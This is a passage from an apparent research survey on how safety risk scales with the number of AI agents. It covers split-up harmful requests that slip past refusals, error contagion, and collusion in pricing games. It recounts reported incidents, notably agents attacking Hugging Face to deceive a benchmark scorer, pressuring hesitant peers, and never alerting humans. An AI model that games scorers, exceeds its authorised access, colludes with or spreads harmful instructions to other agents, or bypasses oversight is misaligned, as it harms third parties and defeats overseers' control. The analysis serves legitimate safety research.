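A single agent sees the whole of a harmful request and usually refuses it. When a coordinator divides the request among specialists, each may receive a small step that looks harmless. On browser tasks, the system refused 75% of harmful requests at the planning stage with one agent, and 40% with a coordinator and two specialists. The all-to-all arrangement did better than the single agent on these tasks, probably because every agent could see the goal.

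Most of the multi-agent arrangements were less safe than one agent, but no topology was always best or worst. Adding specialists didn't have a consistent effect either. Going from two specialists to four lowered the share of harmful tasks completed in coding but raised it from 5% to 9% in desktop tasks, though that rise was only from two tasks to four out of 44. Like the 17-fold error amplification that Kim and colleagues estimated, these figures compare arrangements of a few agents and can't be used to calculate β.

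The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement of agents. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement, and none of the coding ones. A weaker model, Qwen3-VL, went from 9% to 40% on browser tasks when a coordinator and two specialists replaced the single agent. Better safety training may remove much of the problem, although on desktop tasks even strong models became more vulnerable when they simply delegated the work. Hagag and colleagues didn't test systems with a separate monitor, which might have caught some of the divided requests.

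A developer who tested only usefulness could easily miss this risk. The coordinator with two specialists succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary browser tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent, so the developer would have favoured the arrangement that completed almost four times as many harmful tasks.

### What the security literature can attribute to interaction

An agent in a multi-agent system can fail without the other agents causing it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, distinguishes four cases. A lone agent might fail in the same way, interaction might make an existing failure worse, the failure might appear only when agents combine, or it might be one, such as collusion, that can't be defined for a single agent.

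Telling these cases apart requires the right comparison, which most studies don't make. Of the 44 works in the review that mainly evaluate security, 21 study failures that a single agent could also have, but only six of those compare the system with a single agent. Failures with no single-agent equivalent appear in 36 of the 44, since some works study both kinds. A good test for these failures keeps the same agents but changes how they are connected, for instance by removing a link, and only 12 of the 36 works do this.

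The literature helps even less with estimating β, because only 18 of the 44 works report exactly how many agents they used. Yang and colleagues also caution that interaction doesn't always make a system less secure. For most published failures, then, we don't know whether the same agents would have failed less, more or equally often working alone.

### When one member is weaker

Developers often give routine work to cheaper models, which can cost a tenth as much per token. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested how this affects safety in two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Agents had to use a set of files to answer 180 questions about invented facts. The researchers had added records that contradicted the correct ones, but that a careful reader could recognise as false. The table shows how many of the 180 answers followed a false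 record.

| Product and test | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker helper | Strong model with equal helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several kinds of false record | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation to an equally strong helper did almost no harm, so the weaker model seems to be the cause. But the paper's title slightly overstates the result, because in the second test the system did far better than the weaker model, though far worse than the strong one. The system also didn't simply repeat the weaker model's mistakes. In the first test, it missed only 5 of the 22 questions the weaker model got wrong, and it missed 15 that the weaker model got right. Some of this difference is chance, because repeated measurements of the same question disagreed 13% of the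 time.

The strong models did not resist every kind of false record. With another kind, the strong model in Codex was wrong on 172 of 180 questions when working alone, so a weaker helper could add few errors. The weak member determines the system's safety mainly when a false record would mislead it but not the strong model, and the strong model relies on its report.

Those reports often left out the warning signs. When the strong model in Claude Code read several kinds of false record directly, it noticed every time that the record lacked a proper origin. The weaker helper's reports mentioned this in only 96 of 180 cases. In a smaller test, a system that had given 15 wrong answers out of 40 gave none when the strong model had to read the original record itself. So the danger comes less from having a weak member than from letting the other agents rely on its reports instead of reading the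 evidence themselves.

Wang and Mannby didn't vary the number of agents, but their result suggests how that number could matter. If 5% of the available agents are careless and a developer picks at random, a group of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one. Best-of-N works because a larger group tends to have a better best member, but its worst member also tends to be worse. This effect alone doesn't make risk superlinear, because Boole's inequality also applies here. But if developers use cheaper models as their groups grow, the average agent becomes more likely to fail, and β could rise above 1.

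### Failures with a shared cause

Agents can fail at the same time without interacting, for example because they run on the same model or read the same misleading web page. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing, so the expected number of failures is one. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million.

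Now suppose that in half of all runs, a shared cause creates a 1% chance that all 100 agents fail and a 99% chance that none do. In the other half, they fail independently as before. Each agent still has a 1% chance of failing, and the expected number of failures is still one, but the correlation between any two agents' failures (ρ) is now 0.5. The chance of at least one failure drops to 32%, while the chance that all 100 fail rises from practically zero to 1 in 200.

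Whether this is worse depends on how harm adds up. If every failure does the same amount of harm, the correlation doesn't change expected harm. If a single failure would ruin everything, the correlation cuts the risk in half. Correlation increases expected harm when many failures at once do more damage than the same number spread over time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the example of an electricity grid run by AI agents, where a mistake could cause a widespread blackout. A grid can usually cope with one faulty controller but not with a hundred at once.

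A simple way to represent this is to let harm grow with the square of K, the number of agents that fail, so that ten simultaneous failures do 100 times as much damage as one. The expected value of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. If each agent fails with probability q, then

expected harm = (Nq)² + Nq(1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) derives the second term, the variance, for agents that compete for a shared resource. The factor in square brackets is the same one that reduced the effective number of agents, where it measured how much of the benefit of averaging was lost. Here it measures how much more the number of failures varies.

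For 100 agents with q = 1%, the first term is 1. Without correlation, the second term is 0.99, so expected harm is about 2 units. With ρ = 0.5, the factor in brackets is 50.5, so the second term is about 50 and expected harm is about 51 units. The example above gives the same result. Half of all runs have a 1% chance of causing 100² = 10,000 units of harm, which adds 50 units to expected harm, and the other half, in which agents fail independently, adds about 1.

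| Agents | Expected failures | Expected harm, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 110 | 209 | 5,055 |

With ρ = 0.5, expected harm grows almost exactly with N² over the whole table. Without correlation, it still grows faster than N, with a β of about 1.3 between 10 and 100 agents and 1.7 between 100 and 1,000. Once several agents are likely to fail in the same run, risk becomes superlinear simply because harm grows with the square of the number of failures. Correlation makes risk superlinear in smaller groups and also increases the harm, here by up to about 50 times.

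The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of squared harm. If a thousand agents work for a thousand unrelated families and all fail at once, the total harm may be no worse than the sum of a thousand separate losses.

### How similarly agents behave

Anthropic has seen agents make the same choice even when they had many options. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time and each had to name a branch, a separate line of work in the code repository. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", so any two randomly chosen agents had at least a 35% chance of matching. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent to create something impressive, and over half built either a program that renders images by tracing light or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they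 could have warned each other.

A shared branch name does little damage, and the experiments don't give a value of ρ for serious failures. Anthropic also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude. But the measurements of ρ showed that mixing models removes only part of the similarity. This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a system is.

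Mori and Johnson tested how similar behaviour among agents affects a shared resource. In their main comparison, four agents decided in each round whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only two. They knew these numbers and the recent demand but couldn't communicate. Three or more requests counted as an overload, which would happen in 31.25% of rounds if each agent tossed a coin. Groups of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5, overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%.

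The comparison between large and small models is weak because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, and the paper gives no margins of error. In groups of three agents with room for one, changing only the personality from cautious to optimistic raised the share of rounds with an overload from 25% to 89%.

The overloads don't show that the agents' requests rose and fell together from round to round either, because four independent agents that each made a request 74% of the time would also cause an overload in about 72.5% of rounds. The agents may simply have shared a bias towards asking too often. This would harm the resource just as much as correlated requests, but the remedy would be for the agents to ask less often rather than to take turns.

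Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, changed one factor at a time in groups of seven very small, old models. Varied models that learned from their results caused more overloads than a simple population when the resource could serve less than about half the agents, but caused fewer overloads when it could serve more than that. The simple population had an advantage because its agents made random requests at a rate Johnson had matched to the capacity.

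Johnson's explanation for the overloads shows how grouping can limit simultaneous failure. If all seven agents move together, they contribute 7² = 49 to the variation in demand. If they split into opposing groups of three, three and one, they contribute only 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. If N agents always form groups of a fixed size s, the N/s groups contribute s² each, or N × s in total. Variation then grows in proportion to N, and it grows with N² only if the groups grow with the population.

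*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that current models make the same choices at the same time. Sixteen agents based on GPT-6 Luna each had one job to run on either of two servers. One server could process six jobs per round and the other two, so a well-coordinated group would have finished in two rounds. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server in the first round. The ten whose jobs weren't processed then all switched to the smaller server, and the eight still waiting after that all switched back. This happened in all 12 groups, so each had completed eight jobs after two rounds instead of 16. The groups finished sooner when the agents couldn't see the request counts.

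In a second test, nine agents learned that the larger server was working again after a failure. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose it in every group that knew how it could recover, so each of these groups completed six jobs when eight were possible. Selfishness doesn't explain this, because if the other eight choose the larger server, an agent has only a two in three chance of success there, while the smaller server would certainly accept its job.

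Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents numbers, without saying what they were for. In some groups every agent got the same number, and in others each agent got a different one. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, different numbers spread the requests across both servers, and more jobs got done. Overall, the agents chose each server about as often as they did with identical numbers, so the extra completed jobs came from making the agents' choices less alike.

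## How errors and harmful behaviour spread between agents

Agents that run on the same model can fail at the same time without communicating. When agents do communicate, one agent's failure can also cause another's, so a single mistake may spread through much of the system. Whether it spreads that far depends on whether the system has crossed a threshold, and adding agents can push the system across it.

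### How a failure passes from one agent to another

Suppose one agent in the flat search misreads a listing and writes on a shared message board that an agency takes deposits before viewings. Some agents that read this believe it, pay deposits and repeat the claim in their own posts, where more agents read it. A malicious instruction can spread the same way, and so can a bad practice, such as booking five viewings for the same hour and cancelling four.

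An error spreads when one agent makes it and another reads it, adopts it and passes it on. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between inventing an unsafe strategy and following one that another agent supplies. An agent that almost never invents an unsafe strategy may still readily follow one. Testing single agents on ordinary tasks would therefore show how often errors start, but not how far they spread.

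Agents can pass on errors without messaging each other directly. Yang and colleagues point out that shared memories, plans and summaries can reintroduce an error after the original exchange has ended.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people to whom one infected person passes it. For agents,

R = contacts × chance of adoption

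Contacts are the agents that read what an affected agent writes, and adoption means that a reader accepts the error and passes it on. (This R is unrelated to the R(N) that stood for risk earlier.)

If R is below 1, one affected agent leads to R others on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. The average outbreak, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If R is above 1, each round tends to be larger than the last until few unaffected agents remain. In a large system, an outbreak that takes off reaches a share S of the agents, where

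S = 1 − e^(−RS)

The formula follows from an agent's chance of escaping the outbreak. If a share S of the system is affected, each agent receives R × S successful transmissions on average, and its chance of receiving none is e^(−RS). Some outbreaks die out early by chance. In this model, the probability that an outbreak grows large is also S, so the average outbreak reaches about S² × N agents.

Suppose every agent in the flat search reads the whole board, and each reader has a 2% chance of adopting a given false claim. With N agents, each post has N − 1 readers.

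| Agents | R | Average outbreak | Share reached if it takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 | 1.6 agents | – |
| 100 | 1.98 | about 63 agents | 79% |
| 200 | 3.98 | about 192 agents | 98% |
| 1,000 | 19.98 | nearly all | nearly 100% |

The hundred agents are no more gullible than the twenty. R passes 1 at 51 agents only because each post has more readers.

This can make the risk exponent β much larger than 1. If every agent is equally likely to make the first error, going from 20 agents to 100 produces five times as many first errors. It also makes the average outbreak about 39 times as large, so the expected number of affected agents rises about 195-fold, which corresponds to a β of 3.3. β is close to 1 far below the threshold, where errors barely spread, and settles at 2 far above it, where nearly every outbreak reaches every agent. An auditor who measured β only in small systems could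 miss the jump.

### What the simple model leaves out

Real agents may check a claim before they repeat it, and they may later correct themselves. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, include both possibilities. When all agents are alike, their formula amounts to

R = contacts × exposures per contact × share of agents still open to the claim × chance of adoption

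Checking a claim in advance reduces the share of agents that might still accept it, and faster correction reduces the number of exposures. If half of the hundred agents in the example had already verified the agency's rule, R would fall from 1.98 to 0.99, just below the threshold.

Agents also have limited attention. If each agent on the board reads only 30 posts, each post has about 30 readers on average, however many agents there are. R then stays at 0.6 and the average outbreak at 2.5 agents, whether the system has 100 agents or 10,000, so β is 1. With a 5% chance of adoption, however, R would be 1.5, and an outbreak that took off would reach 58% of the agents in a system of any size, so β would be 2. When contacts don't grow with N, adding agents can't push a system past the threshold, but if it is already past it, risk still grows faster than N.

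Niu and colleagues prove a similar result for senders. If each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, adding recipients weakens each link and leaves R unchanged. In small groups, R alone doesn't determine how far a claim spreads. In their simulations of 32 agents with R fixed at 1.2, the chance that at least seven agents would adopt the claim ranged from 16% to 28%, depending on the number of links.

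The simple formula also treats each exposure as a separate chance. An agent that reads the same claim from ten others might take their agreement as confirmation, in which case the formula would underestimate the spread.

### A model of financial stability

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies similar mathematics to groups of agents that do things such as trade or move money. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. The paper is preliminary, and its results come from theory and simulation with illustrative numbers, not from measurements of real agents.

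In the basic model, all agents run on the same underlying AI model, and each agent's harm has two sources. A shared shock, such as a faulty update, occurs in 3% of cases and causes every agent a loss of one unit. Each agent also makes its own mistakes, which cause an average loss of 0.15 units. The expected loss per agent is therefore 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18 units.

Nagaraj and Lee measure risk as the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases. In a large group, harm from individual mistakes averages out to 0.15 per agent in every case. The shared shock doesn't average out, and it occurs in three of the worst five cases in every hundred. As agents are added, risk therefore levels off at 3/5 + 0.15 = 0.75. Without the shock, it would approach 0.15.

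This floor applies to harm per agent, so in those cases the group's total harm grows in proportion to N, and β is 1. Mistakes therefore don't cancel out in a way that makes a larger group safer, but the floor doesn't make risk superlinear.

The agents in this model can also react to each other. If each agent adds a share w of the others' average harm to its own, these reactions prompt further reactions and multiply all harm by 1/(1 − w). With w = 0.6 the multiplier is 2.5, which raises the floor from 0.75 to about 1.9 and the expected loss by the same factor. The multiplier doesn't depend on the number of agents either, unless agents in larger groups copy each other more.

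Copying can create a floor among agents that have no model or shock in common. Suppose they copy 10% of the others' average in normal times and 60% in a crisis, which occurs 3% of the time. In a very large group, harm per agent is 0.29 in the worst 5% of cases, compared with an expected loss of 0.17. This result assumes that agents copy more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. Ordinary copying may therefore be weaker among agents than among people.

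Free communication between agents can raise R, the average number of other agents to which each affected agent passes a fault. Suppose a fault spreads through technical links, such as shared passwords, with an R of 0.8. An operator who checked only these links would consider the system safe, because outbreaks die out when R is below 1. If agents can also persuade each other through messages, and this adds 0.4, R rises to 1.2. In a simulation of 4,000 agents with this R, an outbreak that took off reached 31% of them.

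Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent persuaded by a message then spreads the fault through both channels. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the larger number, 0.8, determines whether the system crosses the threshold, and the system stays safe. The model also fixes the number of contacts per agent, so it shows how more communication can push a system past the threshold, but not that more agents would.

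### Experiments with groups of language models

Two studies from 2024 showed that harmful content can spread between agents. In *Agent Smith*, as Wu and colleagues describe it, a harmful image placed in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as agents interacted in pairs. *Prompt Infection* used text and showed that one compromised agent could pass malicious instructions to others, according to Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. Models have changed a great deal since then, so newer tests are a better guide to how likely agents are to adopt harmful content from each other.

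Wu and colleagues measured how often AI agents took prohibited actions in 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, agents in the four main set-ups did so 0% to 5% of the time. When they took over work in which a prohibited action was already under way, they carried it out 40% to 95% of the time. They were 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to do harm when taking over such work than when someone asked them directly for the same thing.

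With a 40% chance of adoption, three contacts would be enough to raise R above 1. But the 40% figure probably overstates the chance in ordinary conversation, because the agents received the unsafe work as their own preceding steps and only had to continue it. A message from another agent would be easier to question. The researchers also tested only one handover at a time and didn't observe an outbreak.

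In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents share a coding project and instructed one of them to promote an idea to the others. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas spread more easily. In one group of Haiku agents, enthusiasm for whales led to a project to preserve whale sounds.

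The idea's spread depended heavily on which agents could message each other. Few agents adopted it when the first agent could message only one other, which could then reach the rest. However, the researchers had developed the messages in a group where the first agent could reach everyone, so messages designed for a longer chain might spread better. They conclude that such ideas pose a real but currently limited risk.

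*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested larger groups of 30 agents that exchanged files. Harmful instructions reached 90% to 100% of the agents based on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 60% to 80% of those based on GPT-5.6 Luna. The instructions spread at a roughly constant rate, reaching about one new agent every two time steps, or every two to three steps with Luna. The simple model would predict that the spread accelerates at first. The steady pace suggests that the frequency of file exchanges limited the spread more than the agents' resistance did, so more frequent exchanges might have spread the instructions sooner.

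Ordinary mistakes can also spread. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems by planting an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the error, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. The researchers also fitted a model of spread to different patterns of connection between agents, and estimated that agents corrected themselves at a rate of at most 2.5% per round.

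How far an error spread depended on where it started. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with another agent reached only 10% to 16% of them. The source of a claim also affected how likely agents were to adopt it. In a separate test with LangGraph, one of the two frameworks, a plain false claim in an ordinary message corrupted the final result in at most 12% of runs. When the researchers made the claim look credible, it corrupted the result in at least 98% of runs.

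Niu and colleagues varied the number of links among six agents based on Grok 4.3. They planted a false claim with one agent, which was linked to two, four or five others. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of these linked agents adopted the claim, which is a third in each case. This matches the prediction that the number of adopters equals the number of contacts multiplied by a constant chance of adoption.

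The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the test measured how well Grok followed instructions, not how easily it believes mistakes. Each agent had its own source with a stated reliability, and in all 420 decisions Grok followed the rule of accepting the false claim whenever its own source was less reliable than its neighbour's. With five neighbours, the claim also stopped spreading after one step, even though the first agent had passed it to 1.67 others on average. Only two of the six agents had a source unreliable enough for them to accept the claim, so there were soon no agents left to convince.

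The experiments with current models show that both parts of R can be large. They varied the model, the topology or the handover but didn't compare groups of different sizes, so the jump between 20 and 100 agents remains a prediction.

### What it costs to stop the spread

Central checking reduces the chance that agents adopt an error from messages they read. Xie and colleagues placed a checker between agents that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has confirmed. It prevented the error from reaching the final result in at least 89% of runs. In its strictest setting, the checker looks up evidence for every uncertain claim and returns messages containing false claims for rewriting, which takes more time and computing. A less intensive setting does this only for claims from influential agents, such as those that combine others' work.

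A central checker can also become a weak point. If it confirms a false claim, every agent may then treat that claim as verified. Yang and colleagues add that a monitor with access to the whole system detects problems better but also concentrates sensitive information and control in one place.

Warning the agents takes fewer resources. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. But an agent that has learned to distrust other agents may also reject their good ideas. Wu and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, found that defences against instructions that spread between agents could impair collaboration. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing agents' memory and limiting their permissions may stay effective for longer than filtering messages.

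Dividing agents into separate groups reduces both the number of contacts and the largest possible outbreak. Splitting the hundred agents in the flat search across five boards of 20 would lower R from 1.98 to 0.38. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, agents kept the same number of contacts within their smaller groups, so R stayed at 2. Splitting the system into 16 groups still reduced the largest outbreak from 80% of all agents to 5%. If groups stay the same size as the system grows, expected harm grows only in proportion to N.

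This protection fails if errors start in many groups at once, or if the groups aren't really separate. Wu and colleagues found that supposedly isolated test runs in mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, could exchange information because the tool's default settings put them on the same network. Disconnecting the receiving agent from the network stopped the exchange, but an agent without network access also can't search the web or download software.

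Separation also keeps useful discoveries from spreading. In Park and colleagues' digit task, agents in a separate group would never have seen the compact design that the team adopted. The loss may be small when each group can work on the whole problem independently, and Wang and colleagues' small separate teams beat one large team. Separation would probably do more harm on a large software project, where every part has to fit the others.

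Limiting each agent's contacts reduces its accuracy by an amount that Niu and colleagues can calculate. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. An agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. The number of neighbours it can have before R reaches 1 depends on how easily agents accept a false claim.

| Chance that an exposed agent accepts a false claim | Neighbours needed for 90% accuracy | Most neighbours with R below 1 |
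|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | 31 (everyone) |
| 1/3 | 16 | 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12 |

No topology in the last row meets both requirements. But the voting formula still gives 87% accuracy with 12 neighbours, so staying below the threshold would lower accuracy by only three percentage points.

The example also assumes that agents make independent mistakes. Mistakes by real language models have been measured to be highly correlated, so extra neighbours improve accuracy less than the formula predicts. Removing some neighbours would therefore reduce accuracy less, although it might be impossible to reach 90% accuracy with any number of them. Niu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, which found that moderately sparse networks could suppress errors while preserving useful information.

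*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how single agents respond to errors and combines these responses to predict how strongly errors will spread through systems with different topologies. The predictions are relative, so they could help a developer choose between two designs, but the safer design may still have an R above 1.

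## Agents that act together or against each other

An error can spread through a group even when no agent is trying to spread it. Agents can also pursue a harmful aim together, dividing the work, sharing what they discover and encouraging members that hesitate. If their aims conflict, they may sabotage each other. The evidence on this behaviour comes mainly from one very large incident and several small experiments.

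### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 used a message board that agents had set up without permission, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

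Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, and on the board, where agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, so many of the counts are approximate.

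The trouble started with tasks the agents couldn't solve. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to get the flag for any task without using the named flaw. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had found the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer.

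The attack grew out of this search, as agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about the scorer. METR analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' records, so most had more than one motive. The scorer never made the check the agents feared. They ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, but OpenAI says none of this improved their scores.

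### How the agents organised themselves

Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a new agent appeared with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining budget, and the founder passed on its notes. The new agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

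Agents specialised in different parts of the work. They agreed on rules for shared equipment that let an agent veto a plan or ask others to hold off. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing important messages cryptographically.

The group could also run experiments that no single agent could. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never see what the scorer does next. Agents that were about to finish left automatic messages on the board to inform the others. Some agents recruited volunteers to risk failing their own tasks for this information. METR believes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Nobody tested this, but it is hard to dispute when an experiment ends the run of the agent performing it.

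Other agents' participation also gave hesitant agents a reason to go on. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that paused because its plan was unauthorised. A fellow agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Occasionally, other agents held one back. When an agent asked permission to email a dataset's owner, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

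Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. Most of them had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived after it, because few of the active agents stayed out. METR describes one agent that refused outright. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

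The 90% figure comes from an investigation that covered only agents using a forum devoted largely to cheating, so it doesn't show how many others noticed the forum and stayed away.

### What the incident shows about numbers

The incident shows that hundreds of agents can act together without instructions to do so. It doesn't show how the probability of this grows with N, because there was no comparison run with 100 or 1,000 agents. It also isn't clear which number to use for N, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 used the board, and about 700 attacked.

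The model and its training may explain the behaviour as much as the number of agents does, so a thousand copies of another model might not have acted this way. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that was unusually persistent. According to OpenAI's technical report, this model had been in training while agents were using an earlier unauthorised board. OpenAI believes the habit began when models generalised from training in which they were supposed to work together. Many of the tasks were also impossible, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test.

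Changes during the incident also don't isolate the effect of the number of agents. The share of agents on the board working on Hugging Face's systems rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way in. But OpenAI had launched further batches of agents on July 10 and 11, so the number of agents grew at almost the same time as the discovery.

The number of agents, N, could plausibly matter at the start, when some agent has to set up a board. At least two agents did so independently within about five hours. If one agent in 10,000 starts a board, a developer who tests 100 agents has a 1% chance of seeing one, while a developer who tests 20,000 has an 86% chance. Once a board exists, the number of agents that can join it also grows with N. If a fixed share of them join, the expected number of participants grows almost as fast as N² until a board is nearly certain, and in proportion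 to N after that.

### What shared discoveries add

Sharing discoveries can raise a group's chance of success much faster than adding separate attempts does. Suppose an attack takes three steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of managing any given step. An agent working alone has to manage all three, so its chance is 0.01³, or one in a million. In a group that shares its results, only one agent has to manage each step, and then all of them can try the next. If q is an agent's chance of managing a step and m is the number of steps, the group's chance of completing the attack is

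P(N) = [1 − (1 − q)^N]^m

| Agents | Working separately | Sharing discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.99% |

Going from one agent to ten raises the sharing group's chance of success about 870-fold, a risk exponent β of 2.9. While success is unlikely, P is roughly (Nq)^m, so β is close to the number of steps, m. Between 100 and 1,000 agents, β falls to 0.6 because P can't exceed 1. For agents that work separately, β is about 1 throughout the table.

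The attack on Hugging Face had this structure. One agent found working login details and the first weakness in the company's systems, and another found a way to run code there. The formula probably overstates the advantage, because copies of one model tend to get stuck at the same step. The formula also applies to useful work, and could help explain why Park and colleagues' teams of three and five, which shared their findings, had a capability exponent above 1.

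### Collusion between competitors

The agents on the board had little reason to compete, because a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Sellers in a market, by contrast, gain at each other's expense, which should make it harder for them to cooperate.

Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents in a pricing game. The game was a version of Bertrand competition, an economic model in which buyers choose the cheapest seller, so sellers with equal costs undercut each other until almost no profit is left. Every agent had the same wholesale cost and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

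Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded without communicating directly, by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public list. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because competition would also push identical sellers towards the same price. How far the price stayed above cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report it. Anthropic also doesn't break down the results by group size, so we can't tell from this game whether eight agents colluded less than three did.

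Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found similar behaviour in a wider set of simulations, with 15 scenarios that each covered a different way a group can fail. Sellers with no explicit communication channel sometimes drifted into keeping prices high, and warnings against collusion often failed to stop them. In a scenario about cheap computing time, two agents gave each other priority while others waited. In another, a majority gradually won over a moderator that had started with the opposite view.

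The study compares conditions within a scenario while keeping the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed. Huang and colleagues list topology, authority signals, the mix of agents and incentives as examples of what they varied. Group size isn't among them, and the key findings don't compare groups of different sizes, so they can't be used to estimate β. They do show that many kinds of group failure occur.

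Economic theory predicts that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. Suppose N sellers keep prices high and share a total profit of 1 per round, so each gets 1/N. A seller that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If a seller values next round's profit at a fraction δ of this round's, continued cooperation is worth

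(1/N) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (N(1 − δ))

Cooperation pays only if δ is at least 1 − 1/N. This threshold is 0.67 with three sellers, 0.875 with eight, and 0.99 with a hundred. One can also read δ as the chance that the game continues for another round, in which case a cartel of N sellers needs the game to last at least N rounds on average.

Larger groups also find it harder to notice who is cheating. The economist George Stigler made this argument about secret price cuts in 1964. The argument is weaker when every price is listed publicly, as in Anthropic's game.

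Experiments with people broadly support the theory. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, found some collusion between two sellers and none in groups of four or five. But in a 2012 experiment by Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann, groups of two to eight sellers all made higher profits when they could communicate.

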